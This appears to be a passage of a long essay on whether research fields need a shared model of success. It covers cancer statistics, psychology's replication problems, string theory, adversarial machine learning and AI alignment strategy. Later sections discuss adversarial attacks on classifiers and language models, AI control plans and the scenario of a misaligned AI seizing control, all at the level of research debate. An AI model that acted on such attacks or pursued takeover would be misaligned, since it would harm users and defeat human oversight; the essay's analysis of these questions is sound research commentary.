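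Melanoma, a skin cancer, gives clearer evidence that treatment reduced deaths. Its death rate was flat from 1988 to 2013, then fell by 5.9 percent a year until 2017. Changes in sun exposure would probably have taken much longer to affect deaths. Five-year survival for melanoma that had spread to distant parts of the body also rose, from 16 percent in the mid-1990s to 35 percent for recent patients. Since the death rate fell too, earlier diagnosis or better scans alone are unlikely to explain this rise.

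Prostate cancer is harder to interpret. Reported incidence doubled between 1974 and 1990 with no visible effect on deaths, which Bailar and Gornik used to show how testing could distort the statistics. From 1993 to 2012, however, deaths fell by 3.5 percent a year. A government panel advised against screening older men in 2008 and all men in 2012. Diagnoses of advanced disease then rose, and the fall in deaths slowed to 0.6 percent a year. This suggests that screening had saved some lives as well as finding harmless tumours. But Bailar noted in 2003 that deaths had also declined in countries where few men had the test, so screening may explain only part of the fall.

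### Progress without an agreed measure

Cancer researchers largely agreed on the goal, although they disagreed about how much deaths in old age should count. They did not agree on the method or the measure. Death rates fell anyway, which is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that a field cannot make progress until its members share a full account of success.

The disagreement may have done harm. In 2003 Bailar wrote that prevention's share of cancer research funding had grown only slightly since 1987, even though he thought changes in incidence, together with screening, had done far more than treatment to reduce deaths. If he was right, the field could have drifted toward treatment while deaths were falling for other reasons. An official who reported survival rates would have had trouble noticing, because someone who never gets lung cancer isn't counted in its five-year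 survival rate.

Peter Greenwald, who ran NCI's prevention division, had already disputed this picture. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Accuracy of Critical Report Questioned*, that 30 percent of the institute's budget went to research on causes and prevention. He argued that researchers had shown that tobacco caused cancer, and the problem was that society had not acted on it. More prevention research might not have made people give up smoking any sooner, and deep cuts to NCI's treatment research in 1986 might have delayed effective treatment for melanoma patients. Nobody knows which allocation of the money would have saved the most lives.

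Cancer researchers also had data that didn't depend on anyone's theory of cancer or choice of treatment. Since 1933, every US state had been sending death records to the national statistics office. Bailar, his critics and NCI could all use these records to check one another's claims, so an official who preferred survival rates could not keep the death rate out of the argument for long. Many other fields lack such a record and could have the same dispute without ever finding out who was right.

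The death rate and the survival rate are now both improving, so it matters less which one people choose. Survival still gets more attention. In the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026), lead researcher Rebecca Siegel calls it a "stunning victory" that 70 percent of patients now survive at least five years. The 34 percent fall in the death rate appears two paragraphs later.

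## Do psychology, string theory and adversarial machine learning show the same pattern?

Cancer researchers could settle some of their arguments by counting deaths. Critics say three other fields have lost their way without such a check: psychology, string theory, and adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs altered to make a model err. The critics' complaints differ a good deal, and the lack of an end state explains only some of them.

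### Psychology's easy tests

In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl complained that nobody ever refutes theories in the "soft" areas of psychology, such as personality and social psychology. Researchers get excited about a new theory and apply it widely. Then negative results come in, the theory's supporters make excuses, and eventually everyone loses interest.

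When Meehl was a student around 1940, journals were full of articles on "level of aspiration", or how much people expect of themselves. By the 1970s textbooks hardly mentioned it, though nobody had shown that the idea was wrong. In the 1960s psychologists tried to explain why groups take bigger risks than individuals. Someone who reviewed 196 of their papers came to doubt that groups do take bigger risks, and concluded that the original problem was still unsolved after ten years.

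Meehl partly blamed how psychologists tested their theories. They usually tried to reject a null hypothesis, for example that two groups have exactly the same average score. He argued that in soft psychology this hypothesis is practically always false, because so many things influence a person's IQ or school results that two groups could match exactly only by an extraordinary coincidence. Whether a study detects the difference then depends mainly on how precise its measurements are and how many people take part.

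Suppose two groups really differ by 1.5 IQ points, which is a tenth of a standard deviation. A study with 50 people in each group has about an 8 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 5,000 people in each group, the chance is over 99 percent, whatever the reason for the difference. Someone with a worthless theory about which group scores higher will guess the right direction about half the time, so large enough studies will confirm about half of such theories.

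Meehl compared this to forecasting the weather. Nobody should be impressed by a forecaster who says it will rain some time in April, or more in April than in May, but one who names the seven days on which it will rain and gets the number of inches roughly right deserves attention. Physicists often predict exact values, so better measurement makes it harder for a wrong theory to survive, but it made survival easier in psychology, where researchers mostly predicted only that there would be a difference.

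Reviewers then added up the results for and against each theory. They might consider a theory with seven successes and three failures fairly well supported, though Meehl thought the failures counted far more than the successes. But a failure rarely proved a theory wrong, because each test also relied on other assumptions. If an experiment on fear produced no effect, for example, the theory might still be right and the volunteers might not have been afraid.

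### What happened when psychologists repeated their studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes an attempt to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. Statistically significant results appeared in 97 percent of the original studies but only 36 percent of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large. According to The Psychologist, the team saw this as "science behaving as it should", because researchers had volunteered to check their own field's results for little individual credit.

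A later project, SCORE, retested 274 effects from psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports that success rates were similar across the fields. This is some evidence against the idea that agreement makes a field reliable, since Pfeffer found that economists agree far more than sociologists.

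Even the figure of one half is uncertain. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) calculates that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information to show whether a finding held up. Depending on the statistical method, combining each pair of studies ruled out an effect of exactly zero in 59 to 81 percent of cases. Meehl would presumably have replied that ruling out exactly zero is a very weak test.

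Poor record-keeping is another problem. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), 67 teams tried to reproduce the results of 64 recent articles in a leading journal using the same data. They could fully reproduce 58 percent of the articles from the original final datasets, but only 28 percent from the raw data.

Some psychologists think better statistics and record-keeping won't be enough. *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology* (Oberauer and Lewandowsky, 2019) argues that the logical link between a theory and the experiments meant to test it is often weak. If a prediction doesn't follow from a theory, researchers learn little about the theory when the prediction fails, and have little reason to expect the result to hold up. Eronen and Bringmann (2021) describe, much as Meehl did, a large number of overlapping theories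 that psychologists know to be deficient but have never decisively refuted. They welcome attempts to make theories more precise, but think psychologists also need more solid findings for theories to explain.

A missing end state probably isn't the main cause of these problems. Most researchers in personality or social psychology are trying to understand people, which doesn't require agreeing on a condition of the world to bring about. Their trouble was that journals rewarded a proxy, the statistically significant result, which was much easier to get than a good theory. The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation got worse in a similar way, although they all shared the goal of finding the truth.

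Psychology is also a hard subject. Meehl listed 20 reasons why, including that people's behaviour changes how others treat them and that some of the most informative experiments would be immoral. Agreeing on a goal would not remove these obstacles.

Meehl also named five traditions in clinical psychology that he expected to last another 50 or 100 years, among them psychological testing, behaviour genetics and psychoanalysis. Their methods and ideas differed so much that he struggled to find anything they shared, except that their founders had hardly used significance tests. This suggests that work can last without a shared model of success. But his judgement wasn't perfect. He expected attachment theory and dissonance theory to fade before psychoanalysis did, and nearly fifty years later psychologists still teach and study both.

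### String theorists agreed, but could not test their theory

String theorists, by contrast, agreed on a goal and an approach but had almost no experiments to test whether they were right. String theory treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, and its supporters hope to describe gravity and all the other forces with one consistent theory. Many physicists took it up after 1984, when Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that a feared mathematical inconsistency cancels out in certain versions.

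Two books attacked string theory in 2006. Lee Smolin, who had worked on string theory and on a rival called loop quantum gravity, wrote *The Trouble with Physics*. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, wrote *Not Even Wrong*, named after a remark attributed to the physicist Wolfgang Pauli about ideas too vague to test.

Both argued that a field could be busy, prestigious and largely united while losing contact with experiment. Strings are probably so small that seeing them directly would take roughly a million billion times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. The theory also requires six or seven extra dimensions of space, curled up too tightly to notice. By one common estimate, they could curl up in about 10^500 ways, each of which could produce different particles and forces. With so many possibilities, physicists have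 found it very hard to derive a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

Smolin also thought the field was perpetuating itself, because string theorists held so many of the influential posts that a young physicist who worked on anything else was risking a career. He wanted universities to hire more people with independent ideas, even if their work was harder to judge.

String theorists could point to results that might easily have come out wrong. In 1991 Philip Candelas and colleagues used an idea from string theory to predict how many curves of certain kinds fit on a particular geometric space. For one kind they got 317,206,375, but two mathematicians who had counted by computer got a different number. The mathematicians found a mistake in their program, and when they corrected it they got the physicists' number.

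In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count the possible internal states of certain idealised black holes. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had already worked out what a black hole's entropy, a measure of the number of such states, should be:

entropy = (area of the black hole's horizon) / 4

The formula uses units in which the basic constants of physics equal one. Strominger and Vafa's count matched it, including the factor of four.

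These were risky tests in Meehl's sense, because a wrong idea would have been very unlikely to give the right numbers. But they tested whether the mathematics was consistent, and a consistent theory may not describe our universe. String theory, like machine translation in the 1960s, looks more successful when judged by what it contributed to a neighbouring discipline.

The other main defence is that nobody has found anything better. The philosopher Richard Dawid argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that if capable people search for an alternative for a long time without success, this is some evidence that few alternatives exist. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard they looked, and if Smolin was right about hiring, relatively few people were in a position to look. But researchers who worked on rivals such as loop quantum gravity haven't confirmed them by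 experiment either, which suggests that the main obstacle is the difficulty of the subject rather than how string theorists organised themselves.

String theorists shared a goal and largely agreed on how to pursue it, but they could not measure how far away it was. String theory is therefore a poor example of a field without a shared goal, but it is evidence against the idea that agreement alone keeps a field moving toward its goal. Smolin's complaint was partly that string theorists agreed too much.

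### The standard problem in adversarial machine learning

Researchers in adversarial machine learning do want to change something outside their field, since many aim to make AI systems secure. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. Hundreds of researchers then tried to build classifiers that resist such changes.

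They mostly used the same rules. A tester takes an ordinary picture and may alter it slightly, for example by changing each pixel's colour values by no more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The score is

robust accuracy = (pictures the classifier gets right under every allowed change) / (all test pictures)

In practice nobody can try every allowed change, so testers search for one that fools the classifier. If they search badly, the score comes out too high.

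In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked which real attackers would follow these rules. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to make an unnoticeable change to a picture someone else had chosen, and couldn't find a convincing one. Researchers often gave the example of a criminal who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the criminal could knock the sign over instead. Wind also knocks signs over, so the cars' designers need to deal with missing signs anyway.

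Researchers could even improve their standard score by making a system less safe. Many defences increased the number of mistakes on unaltered pictures, which helps a real attacker who can send in any picture.

Ian Goodfellow, who had helped popularise the score, was one of Gilmer's co-authors. He and his colleagues had intended it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. But the best solutions came from training directly for the score, and they did not seem to carry over. The best defence on a set of handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to break it under the standard rules, but it failed every time when Gilmer and colleagues allowed larger changes that left the digits perfectly readable.

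Gilmer and colleagues preferred work on existing problems. One example was a spam filter that other researchers had built to counter a trick spammers were using, though the filter wasn't perfect. Goodfellow partly disagreed with his co-authors. He thought research on small changes could be useful basic science and might later help with the kinds of security they cared about.

People sometimes use "streetlighting" to mean working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on, whether or not it matters to the end state. The standard problem fits this description only partly, because its clear rules made it easy to write a paper and compare scores, but real progress was difficult. By 2018 other researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025)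 puts the later total at more than 50.

### How far the standard score has risen

Public leaderboards with a common test fixed much of the faulty scoring, as the common task method had done for speech recognition. The best-known contest uses CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures of ten kinds of things, such as cats and trucks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record from 71 to 74 percent. By July 2026 the best score was 75.28 percent, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the leaderboard.

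The classifier that scored 75.28 percent got 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures right, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5 percent. Part of this gap comes from the two classifiers' different designs rather than from the defence. Bunzel compared defended classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the defended ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures.

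Bartoldson and colleagues also found that a score of 100 percent would make no sense, because they estimated that about a tenth of the altered pictures had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. People who looked at such pictures also gave the original label only about 90 percent of the time. The estimate comes from a small study, but it roughly matches the level at which the team expected scores to stop rising, however large the classifiers became. Reaching human performance by scaling up current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

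For years, then, researchers had been working toward a standard of success that a perfect classifier could not have met. Speech researchers replaced each task once systems did well on it, but image classifiers never did well enough on this task for anyone to declare it finished.

### From a narrow problem to vague ones

Many researchers have since moved to large language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this made matters worse. They reviewed six areas, including attempts to make a model produce harmful text or forget something, and found that researchers had trouble defining success in all six.

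Research on making models forget shows how success became harder to define and check. Researchers originally wanted a model to behave as if it had never seen one item of its training data, and they could check this by training a second model without that item and comparing the two. Now developers may want a model to forget everything about biological weapons but remain good at biology. Nobody can say exactly which knowledge belongs to which, and retraining a large model for comparison would cost far too much.

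Harmful text is no easier to define. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defence uses a filter that works much like the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score and still miss whatever the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would be perfectly safe but useless, so researchers also have to measure usefulness, and people disagree about that too. Companies change their models without announcing it, and then nobody can repeat an earlier test.

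What counts as success is vaguer in some areas than in others. When an attack tries to trick an AI assistant into sending an unauthorised email, for example, testers can often just check whether it sent the email. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this but say that realistic tests are expensive and that there are too many possible attacks to try.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the objection that the field is finally working on real security, as Gilmer and colleagues had wanted, and that real problems are bound to be messier than toy ones. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true on average, but a determined attacker needs only one method that works, and they see little improvement against such attackers. They want researchers to say whether a paper is about a real danger or about scientific understanding. For scientific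 understanding, they recommend small, precisely defined problems, and they argue that a field that can't solve those is unlikely to solve vaguer ones.

The slow rise of the CIFAR-10 score is weaker support for that last point than it seems, because some of the remaining errors come from faulty labels. A toy problem can also be hard for reasons that don't apply to real systems. For example, a company can limit how often someone may try or add a second check, but the standard rules don't allow for either.

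Defences may also get less outside checking than before. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicts that researchers will expose fewer bad defences for language models than they did for image classifiers, because testing is much more expensive. A weak defence could then stay in the literature because nobody had the resources to show that it fails.

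Of the three fields, adversarial machine learning best fits the argument about shared models of success. Its researchers had a common score but no accepted account of how raising it would protect anyone. But when many of them turned to more realistic dangers, they lost the ability to measure progress. Even if they all agreed that the goal was to stop real attackers from doing serious harm, they would still have to work out how to tell whether a defence was helping.

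### How critics choose their examples

People who worry about drift tend to look for examples among fields that have disappointed someone. This can make a missing end state look guilty even if it is harmless. Suppose there are 100 research fields and 80 of them have no agreed end state. Suppose also that agreement makes no difference, so a quarter of the fields stall either way:

| | Stalled | Flourished | Total |
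|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed end state | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Agreed end state | 5 | 15 | 20 |

If four out of five stalled fields lacked an agreed end state, and the same proportion of flourishing fields did too, these figures would give no reason to think that lacking one makes a field stall.

Few people write books about why an undirected field did well, but undirected research has sometimes proved very useful. In the 1960s the microbiologist Thomas Brock studied bacteria in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park because he wanted to know how they lived there. An enzyme from one of them later made it practical to copy DNA in large amounts, which is now routine in laboratories. In 1940 the mathematician G.H. Hardy wrote that he had never done anything useful, but number theory, one of his main subjects, became the basis of much modern encryption. These examples are also a biased sample,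 because curiosity-driven research that led to nothing useful is mostly forgotten.

Successes with a clear end state can mislead people too. Smallpox eradication is famous, but the failed campaign against yellow fever had an equally clear end state.

The critics' positions also affect which cases become well known. Meehl, Smolin and Gilmer's team knew their subjects well and could spot problems that an outsider would have missed. But Smolin worked on a rival theory, and Meehl recommended methods he was using himself. A field also has to be fairly prominent before anyone attacks it, so small fields that faded quietly are missing from the record.

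A better test would begin with a list of fields chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. Someone would record how far the members of each field agreed on an end state, predict which fields would make more progress, and check ten or twenty years later. Explaining why a field stalled after everybody knows it stalled carries little risk of being wrong. Doll took that risk in 1989, when his analysis implied that cancer death rates would fall as younger generations grew older, and they did. Among the critics of these three fields, Rando and colleagues come closest to making such a prediction, because they warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. If they are right about how hard progress is to measure, whether the warning came true may still be disputed in 2035.

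## Do AI alignment researchers agree on what success would be?

AI alignment researchers largely agree that they want to avoid an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. They agree much less on what they want instead. The world could avoid such a catastrophe in very different ways, for example because nobody ever builds very advanced AI, or because an AI system governs everyone wisely.

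### The rival end states

People in the field have proposed at least six end states, and each would change which work is worth doing:

| End state | Work that becomes urgent | Work that loses much of its value |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system, more capable than any person, runs the world according to human values | Working out what those values are and building a system that reliably pursues them | Ways for people to keep giving the system orders |
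| People use a powerful system for one decisive task, such as shutting down every dangerous AI project, and then it stops | Building a system that does the task and nothing else | A complete account of human values |
| Many systems each do what their own users want, and can compete with unsafe systems | Safety methods that cost almost no performance | Safe designs that are much slower or weaker |
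| Each generation of safe AI systems builds a safe successor | Ways to check work that people could not do themselves | Methods that work only on today's systems |
| Nobody ever builds AI beyond a certain level | Treaties, inspections and ways to track computer chips | Methods for aligning systems that nobody may build |
| People use AI to cooperate and make decisions well enough to avoid destroying themselves | Tools for forecasting, negotiating and checking facts | Aligning superhuman systems, at least for now |

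Competition matters a great deal to technical researchers. Suppose someone finds a way to make AI systems much safer but 30 percent slower. A careful group with a large lead could accept the slowdown, and so could every group if a treaty restrained them all. If safe systems had to compete with unsafe ones for money and influence, hardly anyone would use the method.

The end states also differ in how much they depend on the people in charge. A system that follows orders is probably easier to build than one that knows what is good for humanity, but it gives great power to whoever controls it. That person might abuse this power, or sincerely ask for something terrible. Anyone aiming for obedient systems therefore also needs a plan for who will control them.

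Two other proposals are stages on the way to an end state. In one, governments limit AI for a while and use modest systems to cure diseases and improve people's lives, while researchers learn how to build more powerful ones safely. In the other, a leading AI project uses AI assistants to speed up its own research and turns a small lead into a large one. People who want very different end states can support either stage, so a field could unite behind one of them without agreeing on where it should lead.

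A theory of victory has to include an end state and a strategy for reaching it, and the research group Convergence Analysis has proposed criteria for judging such theories. Some researchers think it is too early to choose an end state, because most technical work is still so basic that it could help with almost any of them. That is plausible for research on how AI models work internally, but less so for research on systems that only answer questions, because that research mostly makes sense if people expect to use such a system for a decisive task.

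### Could better cooperation replace alignment?

The proposal to use AI to strengthen human cooperation differs most from what alignment researchers usually do. In *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, Douglas (2025) observes that almost nobody wants the world to end. If people end it anyway, they will have failed to cooperate, steer their institutions or understand what they were doing. Douglas thinks a sufficiently competent society could largely eliminate the risk of destroying itself, and that AI could help people become that competent. They could then put off the alignment problem for as long as they needed to.

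People could start on this without anyone's permission and make gradual progress, and a society that reasons a little better should also get better at improving itself. But Douglas lists serious difficulties. Governments would need enough power to stop dangerous projects, while voters would still have to be able to keep them from becoming dictatorships. Some people would also knowingly accept a high risk from AI if it might cure a dying relative in time.

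One reader pointed out that in 1980 the internet would have sounded like a wonderful tool for cooperation, but it has not been especially good at this. Douglas replied that a few companies control the most advanced AI, and that their leaders at least worry about extinction, which the head of a social media company has less reason to do. Another reader thought that even people who cooperate well might not understand a new danger in time.

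One reader also doubted that this end state could have a victory condition, since they thought improving a society's judgement was an endless task, with no level at which anyone could declare the society safe. Douglas agreed that the work would continue, and suggested aiming for a point after which people can keep solving new problems as they come up. That is a reasonable goal, but confirming that it had been reached would be much harder than confirming the end of smallpox.

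Few people have worked on the idea so far. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours calls the area immature in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* and suggests that a few hundred thoughtful people should work on it for now.

Detailed accounts of any good outcome are rare. Ammann's *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* offers one and explains why vague accounts aren't much use. An account of success has to fit what its author believes about the world and be honest about how it could fail. Ammann considers the possibilities that one party dominates everyone else and that competition gradually erodes what people value. The account assumes that AI improves gradually and that several powerful parties remain, so someone who expects a sudden leap by one company would need a different account.

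### What 17 experts said would prevent a catastrophe

Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 experts in AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. He asked them to imagine a world that would have suffered an existential catastrophe if the AI safety community had not prevented it, and to explain what the community had done. Their answers fell into five main groups:

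- Eight people mentioned technical solutions, such as thorough safety tests or ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.
- Seven mentioned regulation, though two others said they were not enthusiastic about it.
- Six mentioned spreading a concern for safety among AI developers.
- Four mentioned improving the basic science.
- Three mentioned slowing AI development down, which one other person opposed.

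Some people gave more than one answer, and the interviews did not cover every topic, so someone who left out regulation may still support it. A person could also favour all five without contradiction. These answers are therefore weak evidence of disagreement about the end state. They mostly describe what the field could do rather than what the world would be like afterwards.

The experts disagreed more clearly about the danger. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control, and two rejected it. One of those two, Alex Turner, thought that if an AI system did take over, it would be because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 percent and worried more about extreme inequality, which she put at about 5 percent. She therefore wanted companies to release their models for anyone to use, which someone who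 mainly feared misuse would want to prevent.

A few of the experts objected to the whole exercise because they thought people in AI safety already spent too long on theories of how their work would help. Richard Ngo said he mostly tried not to invent such theories, since understanding things helps in ways nobody can predict. He has a point, because hardly anyone who studied hot-spring bacteria in the 1960s could have predicted how an enzyme from them would later be used. But the field has limited time if the dangers are as close as many of its members believe.

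McLean warns readers against relying heavily on the results. He chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which would make the field look more divided than it is. He also could not interview anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential group that several of his interviewees criticised. Everyone he spoke to took existential risk from AI fairly seriously.

A larger group, 59 people about to attend a meeting of leaders in existential risk work, gave similarly mixed answers to a survey in February 2026. Their estimates of the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Some said disempowerment might be acceptable if the future still reflected human values, while others treated it as a disaster. More research on AI models would not resolve this disagreement about the end state.

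They agreed more about where to put resources. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Opinion leaned slightly against putting more resources into preventing takeovers by misaligned AI, and the opposition came mainly from those who expected AI to take longer to match people at most jobs. Critics objected that the survey's organisers had invited people from only part of the field, and that many of them may have read the same influential memos beforehand.

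### What counts as AI safety?

Researchers also disagree about which work belongs to the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three definitions:

- Under the broadest definition, AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This includes work on biased decisions and breaches of privacy as well as on human extinction.
- Some researchers limit the field mainly to catastrophes that future systems might cause.
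- Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely they are and reduce them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the broadest definition if asked, but behave as though a narrower one were true. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad definition because it lets people judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. The choice of definition also has practical effects, because a field's boundaries influence whom researchers work with, what they read and which experts governments consult.

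None of these definitions supplies a victory condition. Researchers could go on reducing harm for ever. Preventing catastrophe is a more specific goal, but nobody could certify that one will never happen. The engineering definition relies on a method, much as Kuhn's paradigms do, and it could exclude work that an end state requires. As *What Is AI Safety?* points out, research on licensing AI models isn't recognisably engineering. If success meant that nobody ever built dangerous systems, such research might matter more than any engineering work.

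The evidence for this disagreement comes from published definitions and descriptions of organisations, so it can't show how many researchers hold each view. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want the field to include people who study present harms, many of whom have never thought of themselves as part of AI safety. Members of a field defined that broadly would almost certainly disagree more about its goal.

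People who work on the long-term governance of AI have described three things their field might need. The field has strategic clarity if someone has a detailed account of the problem and how present work could help solve it. It has strategic consensus if nearly everyone accepts the same account. It has strategic coherence if different groups' efforts don't seriously damage one another.

A shared model of success requires consensus, but a field might manage without one if each group's goal is clear and their plans are compatible. One group could prepare a treaty while another makes AI systems easier to supervise, as long as neither makes the other's task much harder. Pursuing both would protect the field if one plan turned out to be wrong. But some goals are too incompatible for this. A group that tries to win the race to build advanced AI may well make it harder for another group to get everyone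 to stop building it.

### Is it a mistake to plan around failures?

Many people in AI safety choose their work by thinking of a particular way things could go wrong. For instance, security researchers try to prevent the theft of AI models, and interpretability researchers study how models reason because people might otherwise miss something dangerous. Critics within the field think this misallocates effort. They argue that researchers should spend more time looking for a path to success and finding out what it requires, because people need only one such path but have to avoid every path to disaster.

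The arithmetic looks discouraging for anyone who tackles failures one by one. Suppose there are ten independent ways to fail, and people have a 95 percent chance of avoiding each. Their chance of avoiding all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Completely removing one of the ten dangers would raise this only to 63 percent.

But any path to success has to avoid the same failures, so having several plans doesn't protect against them. Suppose there are three possible plans, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being workable. The chance that at least one is workable is 87.5 percent. If all three also depend on avoiding the ten failures, and the chance of avoiding them is 60 percent, the chance of success is about 52 percent.

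The failures are also unlikely to be independent, because competent governments and careful companies would help prevent most of them. If all ten always happened together or not at all, the chance of avoiding them would be 95 percent.

Thinking about success is still useful, because the choice of plan partly determines which failures people have to face. Suppose a lasting halt to AI development would remove six of the ten dangers but create a new one, such as secret development, with a 90 percent chance of avoiding it. The chance of avoiding all five remaining dangers would be

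0.95⁴ × 0.90 ≈ 0.73

Someone who only tried to reduce the original ten dangers one at a time might never have noticed this option. The example doesn't show whether governments could agree on a halt, and a plan that created several new dangers could easily be worse than having no plan.

A shared model of success can also reveal gaps. If researchers learned how to make an AI system pursue any values they chose, they would then have to decide whose values to use, and might discover that people's values conflict. Technical researchers could easily put this off because it isn't part of any one project and other problems are easier to make progress on. John Wentworth has complained that the field has already drifted toward easier problems.

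Researchers have understandable reasons for concentrating on failures. Most people can agree that a stolen AI model would be dangerous, but describing an ideal future soon leads to arguments about values. Some proposals for success have also alarmed people, especially the idea that one group should use AI to destroy everyone else's computer hardware.

### The plan part of the field shared in 2024

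Some people in AI safety did share a plan, at least for a while. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts by someone who helped to propose one of its main policies, recalls three stages:

1. Buy time, mainly by persuading companies to promise that they would stop if tests showed their models had become too dangerous.
2. Develop AI systems that could do useful research, and keep them under control well enough to rely on their work.
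3. Use that work to find technical and political solutions for much more powerful systems.

The plan's supporters assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but that companies and governments might pause when the danger became obvious. They also assumed that people would not solve alignment in time without help from AI systems. The methods for controlling those systems had to work only until the systems had made researchers two or three times as productive.

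People worked hard on the first two stages. They designed tests for dangerous abilities, developed ways to align and control existing models, and took jobs at Anthropic, the AI company they most trusted. They gave the third stage the least attention, and many hoped to improvise when they reached it.

The results by early 2026 were mixed. *Have we already lost?* reports that most companies' promises were vaguer than its author had wanted, and that Anthropic had weakened its own. AI had also improved quickly, leaving less time. Several ambitious research programmes had not produced a breakthrough, and the US government openly opposed much of what the field wanted. But *Have we already lost?* also says that improvised methods for aligning and controlling AI had kept working on more capable systems than some people had expected, and that Anthropic's models had become about as good as anyone's.

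The author also worries that the field has come to depend on Anthropic, which by 2026 employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. If the company is wrong about an important question, or its commercial interests affect its judgement, few independent researchers may be able to correct it. Several readers thought this was exaggerated, since many organisations work on policy and public opinion. One of them thought it might be true of technical research, because outsiders often can't study the most advanced models.

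This plan combined a detailed strategy with a vague end state. Its supporters knew what they wanted AI systems to help with, but not what a satisfactory solution would look like, so they could count promises, tests and new researchers without knowing how far they were from success. They still agreed on enough to coordinate their work, and the early stages might have been worthwhile for several possible end states.

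Not everyone in the field shared the plan. One reader called it "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre in Berkeley where many AI safety researchers work, and said that another organisation had tried to keep other plans possible. The series is also one person's recollection, written very quickly about two years later. People who shared the plan may have understood it differently at the time, since they had not needed to agree on its last stage.

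Using AI to do alignment research was still controversial in 2026. At a meeting of leaders in existential risk work, some people considered it a workable strategy, while others asked how it differed from building a superintelligent system and hoping for the best.

### What would a slowdown be for?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower improvement in AI models. He wrote that he had become convinced that efforts to prevent risks needed more time to keep up with AI's abilities. Within two days, leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). This might seem to complete the first stage of the 2024 plan on a much larger scale. It also makes the plan's missing ending more important, because people who gain time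 have to decide what to do with it.

Amodei answers in general terms that we should let risk prevention catch up and "make wise use of the time we gain". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is more specific about how to slow down. It proposes laws that would require companies to assess risks, let outsiders test their models and give independent evaluators access inside the companies. Governments could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

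*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported that Anthropic had postponed training a new model. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment.

These proposals mostly concern procedures. A company could wait 90 days without learning anything about whether its model was safe. The smallpox commissions also used a fixed period, but it counted only if health workers had looked for cases and found none. A waiting period for AI would be more informative if evaluators had to look for particular problems and could extend the period when they found one. The power to block training comes closer to such a test, since officials would need some standard for deciding that a model was too risky.

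Amodei opposes a complete pause because he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but this leaves the company to judge what would change its mind. Health officials avoided a similar problem with smallpox by asking outside scientists to check their claims. Amodei's outside evaluators could do the same if everyone first agreed on what they were checking for.

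Amodei and his critics disagree about how much remains to be discovered. Amodei says the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. If the theory is right, a few extra weeks or months per model could be very valuable, because developers would mainly be taking more care over things they already know how to do.

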